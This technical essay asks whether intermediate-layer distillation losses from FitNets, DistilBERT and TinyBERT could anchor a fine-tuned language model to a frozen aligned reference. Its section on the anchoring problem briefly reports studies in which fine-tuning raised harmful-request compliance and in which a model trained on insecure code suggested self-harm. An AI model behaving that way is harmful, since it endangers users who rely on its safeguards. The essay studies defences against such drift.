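# What intermediate-layer distillation teaches about keeping a language model close to an aligned reference

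## What does it mean to match one model's hidden layers to another's?

Intermediate-layer distillation trains one neural network to reproduce both the outputs and the internal computations of another. Engineers developed it to compress models by training a smaller, faster "student" to copy a large, slow "teacher". The method goes back to *FitNets* (2014), by Romero, Ballas and colleagues, which used it on image classifiers. Other researchers later applied it to language models.

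The same kind of loss might also help preserve a language model's good behaviour. Developers often keep training a model after teaching it to behave well, and the later training can undo some of what it learned. The loss would penalise changes in the model's internal computations relative to a frozen copy saved before the later training. There is much more research on compression than on this second use, so it would help to know how much of the compression research carries over.

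### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The Gemma 3 teacher model in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026) has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers.

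Every layer adds a correction to the vectors it receives:

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = h_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell+1}(h_1^{\ell}, \dots, h_n^{\ell})$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $f$ is the computation inside the layer. The correction for one token also depends on the hidden states of other tokens. In models that write text, these are only the tokens before it, while BERT, the older model used in much of the compression work, also uses the tokens after it.

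The mixing between tokens happens in attention heads, of which each layer has several. From each token's hidden state a head computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. The head divides the scores by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the key vectors, and turns them into positive weights that sum to one:

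$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

This operation is a softmax, and the weights $a_{i1}, \dots, a_{in}$ are the attention distribution of token $i$. For token $i$, the head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. In "the dog barked because it was hungry", a head processing "it" might give "dog" a weight of 0.8, so most of the head's output for "it" comes from the value vector of "dog". A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure with its own parameters.

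After the last layer, a matrix converts the final hidden state into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits $z$ into the output probabilities, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. A temperature above one flattens the probabilities and makes the unlikely tokens easier to tell apart. Ordinary training lowers the negative log-probability of the actual next token.

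### Teacher, student and loss

Distillation in its simplest form is output matching: the student trains to give the same probabilities as the teacher. The next word in a training text shows only which token came up. The teacher's probabilities also show how plausible the alternatives were, and so they carry more information per example. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which for a teacher distribution $p$ and a student distribution $q$ is

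$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL divergence from teacher to student is then about 0.085 nats. Swapping the two models gives about 0.092, so their order matters, as it will again for anchoring.

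Matching hidden layers adds a target inside the network. The usual distance between two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length $d$ is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between their entries:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(a, b) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} (a_j - b_j)^2$$

*KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, lists cosine similarity, which compares only directions, as the other common choice.

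Matching hidden layers raises two practical problems. First, the student normally has fewer layers than the teacher, so it needs a rule, called the layer mapping, for which teacher layer each student layer should match. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, trained three-layer students from a twelve-layer BERT, where an evenly spaced mapping might pair student layers 1, 2 and 3 with teacher layers 4, 8 and 12. Second, the student's vectors are often shorter. Guigon and colleagues' smaller student has hidden states of 640 entries and the teacher's have 2,560, so one can't be subtracted directly from the other. The standard remedy is a projection, a learned matrix that converts student hidden states to the teacher's dimensions. It is trained along with the student, and the finished model does not need it.

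Put together, the pieces give the general loss of intermediate-layer distillation:

$$L = \beta L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p^T \,\|\, p^S) + \gamma \sum_{(s,t) \in M} \mathrm{dist}(W_s H_s^S, H_t^T)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the data, and $p^T$ and $p^S$ are the output probabilities of teacher and student.
- $M$ is the layer mapping, a list of pairs in which student layer $s$ goes with teacher layer $t$.
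- $H_s^S$ and $H_t^T$ are the hidden states of all tokens at those layers, and $W_s$ is the projection, which drops out when the dimensions already agree.
- $\mathrm{dist}$ is the distance, often MSE.
- $\beta$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are numbers that set how much each term counts.

Training updates the student and the projections while the teacher's weights stay fixed. Many published methods are special cases of this formula. Setting $\beta$ to zero makes the student learn from the teacher alone, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments, and setting $\gamma$ to zero makes the loss depend only on the outputs. Other methods keep the structure but compare attention distributions, or relations between value vectors, instead of hidden states.

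### The anchoring problem

Before releasing a language model, developers usually give it alignment training, which teaches it to follow instructions, answer truthfully and refuse harmful requests. Developers and customers then fine-tune it by training it further on new material. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that even benign, commonly used datasets can weaken safety behaviour, though less than malicious ones do.

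Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured how much training on harmless data weakens a model's safety. They trained two aligned models for three passes on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions with answers. The attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 2.1 to 12.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.2 to 9.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. When they instead picked the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, Qwen's rate reached 18.4 percent. With examples of middling gradient, it reached only 5.8 percent. The number of training steps therefore doesn't fix the amount of damage, which leaves room for methods that reduce it.

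Training on narrow harmful data can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on code with deliberate security holes may afterwards suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question about lifestyle. One partial explanation, which Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) discuss in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, is that fine-tuning makes the model forget what alignment training taught it. As support, they note that benign data can also produce the effect, to a much smaller degree. A method that reduces forgetting should help if forgetting is a large part of the cause, but it may help less if fine-tuning teaches a new and harmful disposition.

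The anchoring problem is how to let a model learn new things without losing its alignment. Anchoring adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with drift, the model's distance from a frozen reference model. The choice of reference matters when a model goes through many rounds of training. Some continual learning methods compare the model in each round with the model from the round before, so many small drifts can add up to a large one. If the reference is a fixed copy from just after alignment training, the penalty measures the total drift.

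### Three places to put the penalty

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the model in training, $\theta_0$ the weights of the reference, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The most direct penalty is on the weights themselves:

$$\lambda \, \|\theta - \theta_0\|_2^2$$

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommended this penalty for image networks. They pointed out that ordinary weight decay pulls every weight toward zero and so away from its pre-trained value. They also tested a refinement from earlier work, elastic weight consolidation, which multiplies each weight's squared change by an estimate of how strongly the outputs on the old task depend on that weight.

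A hidden-state anchor compares what the two models compute on the same input. With $D$ for the set of anchored layers and $H^{\ell}$ for the hidden states at layer $\ell$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \, \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\ell \in D} \mathrm{MSE}\big(H^{\ell}(\theta),\, H^{\ell}(\theta_0)\big)$$

This is the hidden-layer term of the distillation loss, with each layer paired to itself and no projection. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) make the connection explicit in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, where they fine-tune vision-language models to control robots and describe the frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. They want to prevent forgetting. After ordinary fine-tuning on picking up a green mug, their robot reached for the green mug 90 percent of the time even when the instruction named a pink one. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues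 (2023) proposed a similar penalty for image models, called LDIFS, in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. LDIFS joins the hidden states of several layers into one long vector and penalises the squared distance between the two models' vectors. Kaczér and colleagues use every fifth layer in their language-model version of LDIFS to save memory.

An output anchor compares only the final probabilities:

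$$\lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_{\theta})$$

Some methods compute the divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty on divergence from a reference model as a standard tool in alignment training, where it limits how far each update can move the model. Any method that anchors hidden states to a reference therefore has to improve on an established alternative.

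The weight anchor needs a stored copy of the reference's weights but no data, while hidden-state and output anchors need the reference to process the same text as the model in training, so they act directly only on that text. Running the reference can take little extra memory if developers fine-tune with LoRA, as many do. LoRA trains a small adapter on top of the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged, so the same model serves as the reference when the adapter is switched off.

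### Hidden states as a middle path

Two models with equal weights have equal hidden states on every input, and two models with equal final hidden states and the same output matrix have equal output probabilities. The reverse is not true in either case. Reordering the units inside a feed-forward network, together with their connections, can change the weights a lot without changing any layer's output. Two models can also agree in their outputs on a limited set of texts while computing them differently, and they may then produce different outputs on other texts. A hidden-state anchor is therefore stricter than matching outputs but looser than matching weights, because it constrains the intermediate steps of the computation but not the weights that carry them out.

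Matching hidden states is attractive for alignment on the assumption that the dispositions worth keeping are visible in those states even when the training text never calls for them. For example, a model training on arithmetic sees no requests it should refuse. Matching outputs on that text constrains only the arithmetic answers, whereas matching hidden states might also preserve features that affect refusal. This is a hypothesis. Mukhoti and colleagues conjectured a version of it, that distance between features is a better indicator than distance between weights of what a model still knows. Their first observations could not settle this, because the fine-tuning methods that caused the most forgetting also moved the model furthest by both measures.

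*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives evidence against treating hidden states as a middle path between outputs and weights. The researchers looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. In a small test, they trained a three-layer network on images of digits and of clothing, fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much performance it lost on clothing. KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Squared distance between hidden activations accounted for only 55 percent, about as little as the 58 percent for squared distance between weights with the elastic-weight-consolidation weighting.

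The result has limits. The network was tiny, and in Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments the figure for KL fell to 71 percent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its language models, which would explain about 27 percent of the variation in a linear fit. Raw distance between hidden states could also be a useful penalty even if it predicts forgetting poorly. It counts harmless changes along with harmful ones, but penalizing all of them may still stop the harmful ones, though it would also hinder learning somewhat.

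Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, raise a different objection. A penalty that keeps hidden states in place on a chosen set of prompts still lets the weights change, and the changed model may behave badly on other prompts. They conclude that a defence should constrain both hidden states and weights. The objection matters less in practice the further the penalty's effect spreads beyond the inputs it is applied to, and one observation by Mukhoti and colleagues suggests that it can spread. When they applied LDIFS only to satellite images, the model's features also stayed close to the original model's on photographs of animals, vehicles and traffic signs.

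### Opposite starting points

A compression student starts far from its teacher. Romero and colleagues gave theirs random weights, as did Guigon and colleagues twelve years later. Yu and colleagues also tried copying weights from some of the teacher's layers, but a three-layer student still lacks most of the original network. The hidden-layer loss therefore starts out large, and the closer it pulls the student to the teacher, the better it has worked.

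An anchored model starts as a copy of the reference, so its hidden-state penalty is zero until training on the new task moves it. This avoids much of the difficulty of compression. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) names choosing layers, aligning features and matching their sizes as the method's main difficulties, but two copies of one model have the same sizes and an obvious pairing of layers. The goal also changes, because a distance of zero at the end of training would mean that the model's computations on the texts being compared had not changed, and that it had probably learned nothing from them. A compression experiment can therefore show that a loss transfers a great deal from teacher to student without showing whether the same loss, used as an anchor, would leave the model free enough to learn. Output anchors already have this problem. Kaczér and colleagues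 found that their KL penalty hindered learning on an artificial arithmetic task whose answers differed sharply from the model's habits, and *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) limits its output anchor to a small set of safety-related tokens because restrictions on the whole model often make it less useful.

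## What did FitNets show about training with hints from a hidden layer?

Earlier distillation work had produced students about as deep as their teachers, or shallower. Romero and colleagues wanted students with more layers than the teacher but far fewer units in each. Extra layers let a network build complex features out of simple ones, and narrow layers keep it fast. Such thin, deep networks were very hard to train in 2014, even with the teacher's output probabilities as targets, so the researchers used hints from one of the teacher's hidden layers to start training.

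### The method in two stages

The procedure begins with a trained teacher and a student with small random weights:

1. Choose one hidden layer of the teacher as the hint layer and one hidden layer of the student as the guided layer. Romero and colleagues chose layers near the middle of each network.
2. Add a regressor on top of the guided layer. This is a small trainable layer that converts the student's output there to the size of the hint.
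3. Train the regressor and the student's layers up to the guided layer to reproduce the hint. The student's upper layers take no part.
4. Discard the regressor and the hint loss, then train the whole student on the true labels and the teacher's output probabilities.

The loss in step 3 is

$$L_{HT}(W_{\text{guided}}, W_r) = \frac{1}{2} \, \big\| u_h(x; W_{\text{hint}}) - r\big(v_g(x; W_{\text{guided}}); W_r\big) \big\|^2$$

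Here $x$ is an image, $u_h$ is the teacher's computation up to the hint layer, $v_g$ is the student's computation up to the guided layer, and $r$ is the regressor. The teacher's weights $W_{\text{hint}}$ stay fixed. Apart from a constant factor, this loss is the mean squared error between the two layers. The regressor serves as a projection, but it also applies the hint layer's nonlinear function to the result.

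The networks are convolutional, so each layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a grid of values called a channel. Suppose the student layer has 80 channels, the teacher layer has 192, and each channel is an 8-by-8 grid. A regressor that linked every student value to every teacher value would need about 63 million weights, 25 times as many as the largest student has. Romero and colleagues instead used a convolutional regressor, which in this example could apply one matrix of 15,360 weights at every position, much as a transformer projection applies one matrix to every token.

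In step 4 the student trains on

$$L_{KD}(W_S) = \mathcal{H}(y, P_S) + \lambda \, \mathcal{H}(P_T^{\tau}, P_S^{\tau})$$

where $y$ is the true label, $P_T^{\tau}$ and $P_S^{\tau}$ are the output probabilities of teacher and student at temperature $\tau$, and $\mathcal{H}(p, q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$ is the cross-entropy. Because the teacher is fixed, the second cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so it trains the student in the same way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the temperature was 3 and $\lambda$ fell from 4 to 1 over 500 passes through the data. The hint does not appear in this loss, and affects stage two only through the weights from which the student starts.

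### Students that beat their teacher

The CIFAR-10 teacher had five layers and about 9 million parameters, and it classified 90.18 percent of the test images correctly. A 19-layer student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.61 percent after its 11th layer was trained to reproduce the output of the teacher's second layer. An 11-layer student with one thirty-sixth of the teacher's parameters reached 89.01 percent and ran 13 times as fast as the teacher. On photographs of house numbers, a student had an error of 2.42 percent, slightly higher than its teacher's 2.38 percent.

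These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the hint, because student and teacher also differ in depth and width. For a more direct test, Romero and colleagues trained the same student with and without the hint, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small image patches, some of which contained a face. The table gives the percentage of images that each student misclassified.

| Student | Labels only | Output matching | Hint, then output matching |
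|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.9 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Faces, smaller student | not reported | 4.58 | 2.55 |
| Faces, larger student | not reported | 1.95 | 1.85 |

On the digits, most of the improvement came from matching the teacher's outputs. Adding the hint gained another 0.14 percentage points, or 14 of the 10,000 test images. The hint helped far more on faces when the student was small, removing almost half of the errors.

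Romero and colleagues also varied depth on CIFAR-10 while holding computation constant, so deeper networks had to be narrower. At about 30 million multiplications per image, they could not train networks deeper than five layers on labels alone, or deeper than seven by output matching. They reported training 13 layers with hints, though the deepest network they list for this experiment has 11. At 107 million multiplications, they could train a seven-layer network without hints, and adding hints raised its accuracy from 89.45 to 90.1 percent.

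### Labels made poor hints

Romero and colleagues also tried a simpler hint, training the student's middle layer to predict the class label instead of matching the teacher's hidden layer. They did this either in two stages or jointly, with the middle and output losses applied at the same time. In each case, they trained the output either on labels alone or on both labels and the teacher's outputs. All four combinations failed to train the thin, deep network, and trying several initialisations and learning rates for the joint version with labels alone didn't help.

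The joint training runs more likely failed because they used the class label as the hint than because the hidden-layer loss and the output loss interfered with each other. The two-stage versions failed too, and one of them differed from the successful method only in using the class label as its hint instead of the teacher's hidden layer. Romero and colleagues did not report a run that applied the teacher's hint and the output loss together.

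Putting label targets on every hidden layer made the 19-layer network trainable, but it reached only 88.2 percent accuracy, against 91.61 percent with the teacher's hint. FitNets suggests that a middle layer trained to predict the class may discard information that later layers still need. The teacher's middle layer is a less demanding target because the teacher's upper layers process its output further before predicting the class. The targets of a hidden-state anchor are less demanding in the same sense, because they are states that the model's upper layers can already use.

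### Hints as a starting point

Romero and colleagues offered two explanations for the benefit. The first is that the hint gives stage two a better starting point. A deep network that starts from random weights can fail to make progress in training, and the hint first moves the lower layers to more useful weights. This fits the depth experiment well, because the network trained with the hint and failed to train without it.

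Later work found that much of the difficulty came from the random initial weights. *All you need is a good init* (Mishkin and Matas, 2015) explains that if each layer multiplies the size of its input by $k$, then $L$ layers multiply it by $k^L$. Romero and colleagues drew their weights from between −0.005 and 0.005. In a layer with 32 input channels and 3-by-3 filters, that makes the output roughly a twentieth the size of the input, so the signal nearly vanishes after a few such layers.

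Mishkin and Matas initialised each layer with a random orthonormal matrix, which preserves lengths, and then rescaled its weights until its outputs had a variance of one. They trained the same 19-layer architecture in a single stage, without a teacher, and reached 93.94 percent accuracy, compared with 91.61 percent for Romero and colleagues. Some of this gain may come from the training images, which Mishkin and Matas shifted at random as well as mirrored, while Romero and colleagues only mirrored theirs. On the digits, where neither group altered the images, the error was 0.48 percent with this initialisation and 0.51 percent with hints. Mishkin and Matas also had no trouble training the 11-layer student from any of the four initialisations they tried.

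A change of architecture could also solve the problem. In *Training Very Deep Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) added gates that let each layer pass part of its input through unchanged. Their networks, modelled on two of the FitNets students, trained in one stage without hints. The network modelled on the smaller student scored 89.18 percent, compared with the student's 89.01. Those modelled on the larger student scored at best 92.46 percent, compared with 91.61. Transformers have a similar connection around each layer. In later image networks with such connections, a single hint did no better than output matching. In one comparison in *LIT*, by Koratana, Kang and colleagues (2018), the hint gave 92.68 percent and output matching gave 92.75.

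An anchored model starts as a copy of the reference, so it doesn't need this benefit. Evidence that hints help a network overcome a bad start is therefore only weak evidence about whether a hidden-state penalty can keep a good model from getting worse.

### Hints as regularisation

The other explanation is that hints regularise the student, meaning they restrict what it can learn from the training data in a way that may help it on new data. Romero and colleagues pointed to the seven-layer network at the larger budget, which trained successfully without hints but did better with them. The hint must therefore have done more than make training possible.

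Romero and colleagues compared this with earlier findings on pre-training. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010) reports evidence that pre-training steers a network towards solutions that generalise better. That effect also works through the starting weights, so the two explanations overlap in FitNets. In stage two, the loss has no term that pulls the student back towards the hint. The FitNets code has an option to scale the learning rate of the hint-trained layers during this stage. A low setting would keep those layers close to their stage-one weights, but it would constrain the student less than a penalty on every departure from the teacher's hidden states.

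An anchor relies on this kind of restriction throughout training. But Romero and colleagues argued that guiding a deeper layer leaves the student less flexibility and increases the risk of over-regularisation. They gave this as a reason for choosing middle layers, but reported no experiment that varied only the guided layer's depth.

The warning matters more for an anchor. A FitNets student could move away from the hint in stage two if the hint was a poor fit, but an anchor penalizes every such move until training ends. An anchor on the last layer leaves the model the least room to learn, while one on a middle layer leaves the layers above it free to adapt.

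### Keeping the loss on throughout training

FitNets dropped the hint after stage one, so it never tested keeping the hint throughout training. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2020) came closer to that test in *MobileBERT*, with a thin, 24-layer transformer for mobile phones. They trained every layer to match the teacher's hidden states by MSE and its attention distributions by KL divergence, and compared three schedules with the same number of additional training steps. When the layer losses stayed on alongside the output loss, the student scored 88.2 on SQuAD, a question-answering test marked out of 100. When the layer losses came first and then stopped, it scored 89.7, or 90.0 if the layers learned one after another. They explained that the teacher's hidden layers may not be the best ones for the student, which needs time to adjust without them.

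Internal matching can do more harm in image models. In *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) distilled a transformer into a Mamba model, which uses a running state instead of attention to carry information along a sequence. They trained internal vectors of the student to match the teacher's query and key vectors. On the full ImageNet set of photographs, output matching alone gave 74.56 percent accuracy. Adding the internal loss for the first 50 passes through the data gave 74.85 percent, but keeping it for all 300 gave only 71.34. The teacher scored 72.20, so the student beat it only when free to depart from its internal computations. With a tenth of the images, however, internal matching raised accuracy from 42.0 to 49.2 percent. A regulariser would produce this pattern, since restrictions help most when data is scarce.

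A matching loss can be removed too early. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) describes image generators trained to match the internal features of a separate image-recognition model. Removing the matching loss after 400,000 steps gave better images than keeping it, but removing it after 100,000 gave worse ones. This is partly explained by how the matching loss and the generator's own training loss pushed the weights, which was in similar directions at first, then at right angles, and finally in partly opposed directions.

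Engineers who convert transformers into more efficient architectures still use hidden-layer matching as a first stage. In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), the student learns to match the teacher layer by layer under a squared-error loss before end-to-end distillation. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) also starts by training each new layer to reproduce the output of the attention layer it may replace.

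Anchoring can't use this schedule, because the model could drift for the rest of training once the penalty was dropped. Some of the harm in these experiments may also come from a mismatch between student and teacher that anchoring avoids. A thin transformer or a Mamba model may need different internal computations from its teacher's, whereas a copy of the reference can carry out the reference's computations exactly, although the penalty still conflicts with the new task.

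## Which of the losses in DistilBERT and TinyBERT did the work?

FitNets students started from random weights, so a hint could help simply by giving them a better starting point. DistilBERT and TinyBERT, two compressed versions of BERT, make it easier to separate the effect of a good start from the effect of each loss. Their developers ran ablations, in which they removed one part of the training procedure at a time and measured how much worse the student became.

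Both projects used the base version of BERT as the teacher. It has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and about 110 million parameters. Its developers trained it to predict words they had hidden in ordinary text. To use it for a task such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, engineers replace its word-prediction layer with a small classifier and fine-tune the whole model on labelled examples.

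### DistilBERT's three losses

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, cut the number of layers to six and kept the width, which left 66 million parameters. They trained this student on the text that BERT itself had learned from, English Wikipedia and a collection of books, with a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L_{ce} = -\sum_i t_i \log s_i, \qquad L_{mlm} = -\log s_y, \qquad L_{cos} = 1 - \frac{h^S \cdot h^T}{\|h^S\| \, \|h^T\|}$$

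The first loss is output matching, where $t_i$ and $s_i$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to word $i$ at the same temperature. The second is BERT's training loss, where $y$ is the hidden word. In "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful ...", BERT gives the highest probabilities to "day" and "life" but also some probability to "future", "story" and "world". Only output matching trains the student to reproduce those smaller probabilities.

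DistilBERT's cosine loss compares the directions of the student's and teacher's hidden states, $h^S$ and $h^T$, for the same token. The training code in *big update w/ new weights* (2019), from Hugging Face, where Sanh and colleagues worked, applies this loss only to the last layer. DistilBERT therefore has no loss on the teacher's middle layers.

The ablation used the average score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. Each figure is the change from the full procedure.

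| Change to the procedure | Change in GLUE average |
|---|---|
| No output matching | −2.96 |
| No cosine loss | −1.46 |
| No masked-word prediction | −0.31 |
| All three losses, but random initial weights | −3.69 |

Output matching was the most useful loss, and word prediction added little once the teacher supplied targets. The figures don't fully separate the losses' contributions, though, because a model computes its output probabilities from its last hidden states. The cosine loss and output matching therefore carry much of the same information, and each can partly replace the other. Sanh and colleagues reported no run with both removed, which would have shown how much the teacher's guidance contributed in total.

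The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. In *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022) repeated part of the ablation with 30 percent of the training text. Their GLUE average was 76.7 with all three losses, 76.3 without the cosine loss and 75.2 without output matching. Removing output matching again lowered the score more than removing the cosine loss, but the cosine loss added only 0.4 points, which might be due to chance.

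### A start copied from the teacher

Starting DistilBERT from random weights hurt its performance more than removing any single loss. Normally, the code copies BERT's word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and layers 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 12 into the student. This works because the student's layers have the same shape as the teacher's.

For scale, DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE and BERT scored 79.5, according to the corrected results in Hugging Face's *Distil* documentation. Initializing the student randomly would therefore more than double its gap to the teacher. The comparison is rough because Sanh and colleagues published their ablation before anyone found the bug behind the corrections, which was in the evaluation scripts and had inflated scores on average.

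Copying layers from BERT preserves much of its accuracy even without distillation. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) kept only the bottom six of BERT's twelve layers and fine-tuned them on MNLI, a GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another. This truncated model got 81.1 percent right, compared with 82.4 for DistilBERT and 84.5 for the full BERT. DistilBERT's additional training, which took about 90 hours on eight GPUs, therefore gained 1.3 points over the truncated model.

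A student's initial weights matter partly because distillation is often short. *How to Distill your BERT* (2023) describes pre-trained weights as crucial for students that learn from a teacher only while training on a particular task, because they have little time to learn. A randomly initialised DistilBERT might have caught up if trained for longer, but Sanh and colleagues didn't report such a run.

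DistilBERT's largest effect came from copying the teacher's weights into the student. An anchored model already has all of the reference's layers, so this effect is irrelevant to the choice of penalty. The evidence that copied weights help is also limited to training that continues towards the teacher, on the teacher's own task and kind of text.

### TinyBERT's four losses

Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, wanted a student that was narrower as well as shallower. Their main model has four layers, hidden states of 312 numbers and 14.5 million parameters. It can't copy BERT's layers, because the weight matrices have different shapes, and so it has to learn from losses what DistilBERT got by copying. There are four of them:

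$$L_{\text{embd}} = \mathrm{MSE}(E^S W_e,\, E^T)$$

$$L_{\text{hidn}} = \mathrm{MSE}(H^S W_h,\, H^T)$$

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{h} \sum_{i=1}^{h} \mathrm{MSE}(A_i^S,\, A_i^T)$$

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \mathrm{CE}(z^T / t,\; z^S / t)$$

$E$ is the matrix of word embeddings and $H$ is the matrix of hidden states after a layer, both with one row per token. The projections $W_e$ and $W_h$ are 312-by-768 matrices. The prediction loss again matches outputs, using the cross-entropy between the softmax probabilities of the two models' logits $z$. A temperature $t$ of 1 worked well. Jiao and colleagues paired student layers 1 to 4 with teacher layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, which was the best of the three mappings they tried. They gave every layer the same weight.

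The attention loss needs no projection. For a text of $l$ tokens, each head has an $l$-by-$l$ table $A$ of scores however wide the model is, so the two models only need the same number of heads $h$, here 12. The table holds the raw scores $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, before the softmax. Jiao and colleagues found that the student learned faster and performed better with these raw scores than with the softmax outputs.

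TinyBERT doesn't explain why matching raw attention scores works better than matching the softmax weights, but a small example suggests a reason. Suppose a token's scores for three other tokens are 4, 0 and −4. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. If the student gives the last token a score of −8 instead, its weight falls to 0.000006, which barely changes the MSE on the weights. On the raw scores, the same error adds 16 to the sum of squares. Matching raw scores therefore gives the student a training signal even where the teacher's attention weights are close to zero.

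The same property could be a drawback for an anchor, because the loss would penalise changes that have no effect on the model's behaviour. For example, adding 1 to all three scores leaves every attention weight unchanged but raises the MSE on raw scores from 0 to 1. This matters less in compression, where the student loses little by copying such details.

### Two stages of training

Jiao and colleagues applied the losses in two stages:

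1. In general distillation, the teacher is BERT before any fine-tuning and the text is English Wikipedia, about 2.5 billion words. The student matches embeddings, hidden states and attention scores for three passes through the text.
2. In task-specific distillation, the teacher is a BERT already fine-tuned for the task, and the text is the task's own training set plus altered copies of it. The student again matches the internal layers, usually for 20 passes, and then matches the teacher's outputs for three.

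TinyBERT made 20 altered copies of each training example by replacing random words with substitutes from BERT's predictions or a table of similar words. Its four-layer student averaged 77.0 on the GLUE test sets, compared with the teacher's 79.5, and ran 9.4 times as fast.

Like FitNets, TinyBERT used the internal losses and the output loss in separate stages. Its results therefore can't show how the two interact when applied together, as they would be if developers added an output anchor to a hidden-state anchor.

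TinyBERT's general distillation stage leaves out output matching. Jiao and colleagues report in a footnote that, in preliminary experiments, adding it at this stage brought no further improvement on later tasks once the student was matching embeddings, hidden states and attention. But they scored the student after fine-tuning, when a new classifier had replaced the layer that predicts words, so errors in the student's word probabilities could hardly affect the score. In a model that writes text, those probabilities are its behaviour, so the footnote is weak evidence that an anchor on hidden states makes an output anchor unnecessary.

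### What each loss was worth in TinyBERT

The ablation covers three GLUE tasks: MNLI, whose two test sets both count towards the average; MRPC, the task of predicting whether two sentences mean the same thing; and CoLA, the task of predicting whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Losses in use | MNLI (matched) | MRPC | CoLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8 | 85.8 | 50.8 | 75.6 |
| No embedding loss | 82.3 | 85.0 | 46.7 | 74.1 |
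| No prediction loss | 80.5 | 84.3 | 48.2 | 73.5 |
| No hidden-state loss | 81.7 | 84.1 | 43.7 | 72.9 |
| No attention loss | 79.9 | 82.3 | 41.1 | 71.0 |
| Neither hidden-state nor attention loss | 71.7 | 70.1 | 11.2 | 56.3 |

Attention was the most valuable single target, at 4.6 points, followed by hidden states at 2.7. The 2.1 points for output matching may be an overestimate, because when Jiao and colleagues removed the prediction loss, they trained the final step on the true labels of the original examples. The student therefore lost both the teacher's probabilities and the altered copies in that step.

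Removing both transformer-layer losses lowered the score by 19.3 points, far more than the 7.3-point total from removing each one separately, partly because each can substitute for the other. Jiao and colleagues attribute the large drop to a bad starting point. Without these losses, general distillation has only the embedding loss, which doesn't train the layers above the embeddings. After three passes through Wikipedia, the four transformer layers still had their random initial weights. The student then had to learn the task from the embedding loss and the teacher's outputs alone.

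A comparison in the paper's appendix supports this reading. The same small architecture, given ordinary pre-training with no teacher and fine-tuned on the same tasks, averaged 63.9, well above 56.3. So 56.3 doesn't measure how well output matching works in a model that has already learned language. The paper doesn't report a run in which a well-initialised student matches only the teacher's outputs, which would be the comparison closest to anchoring.

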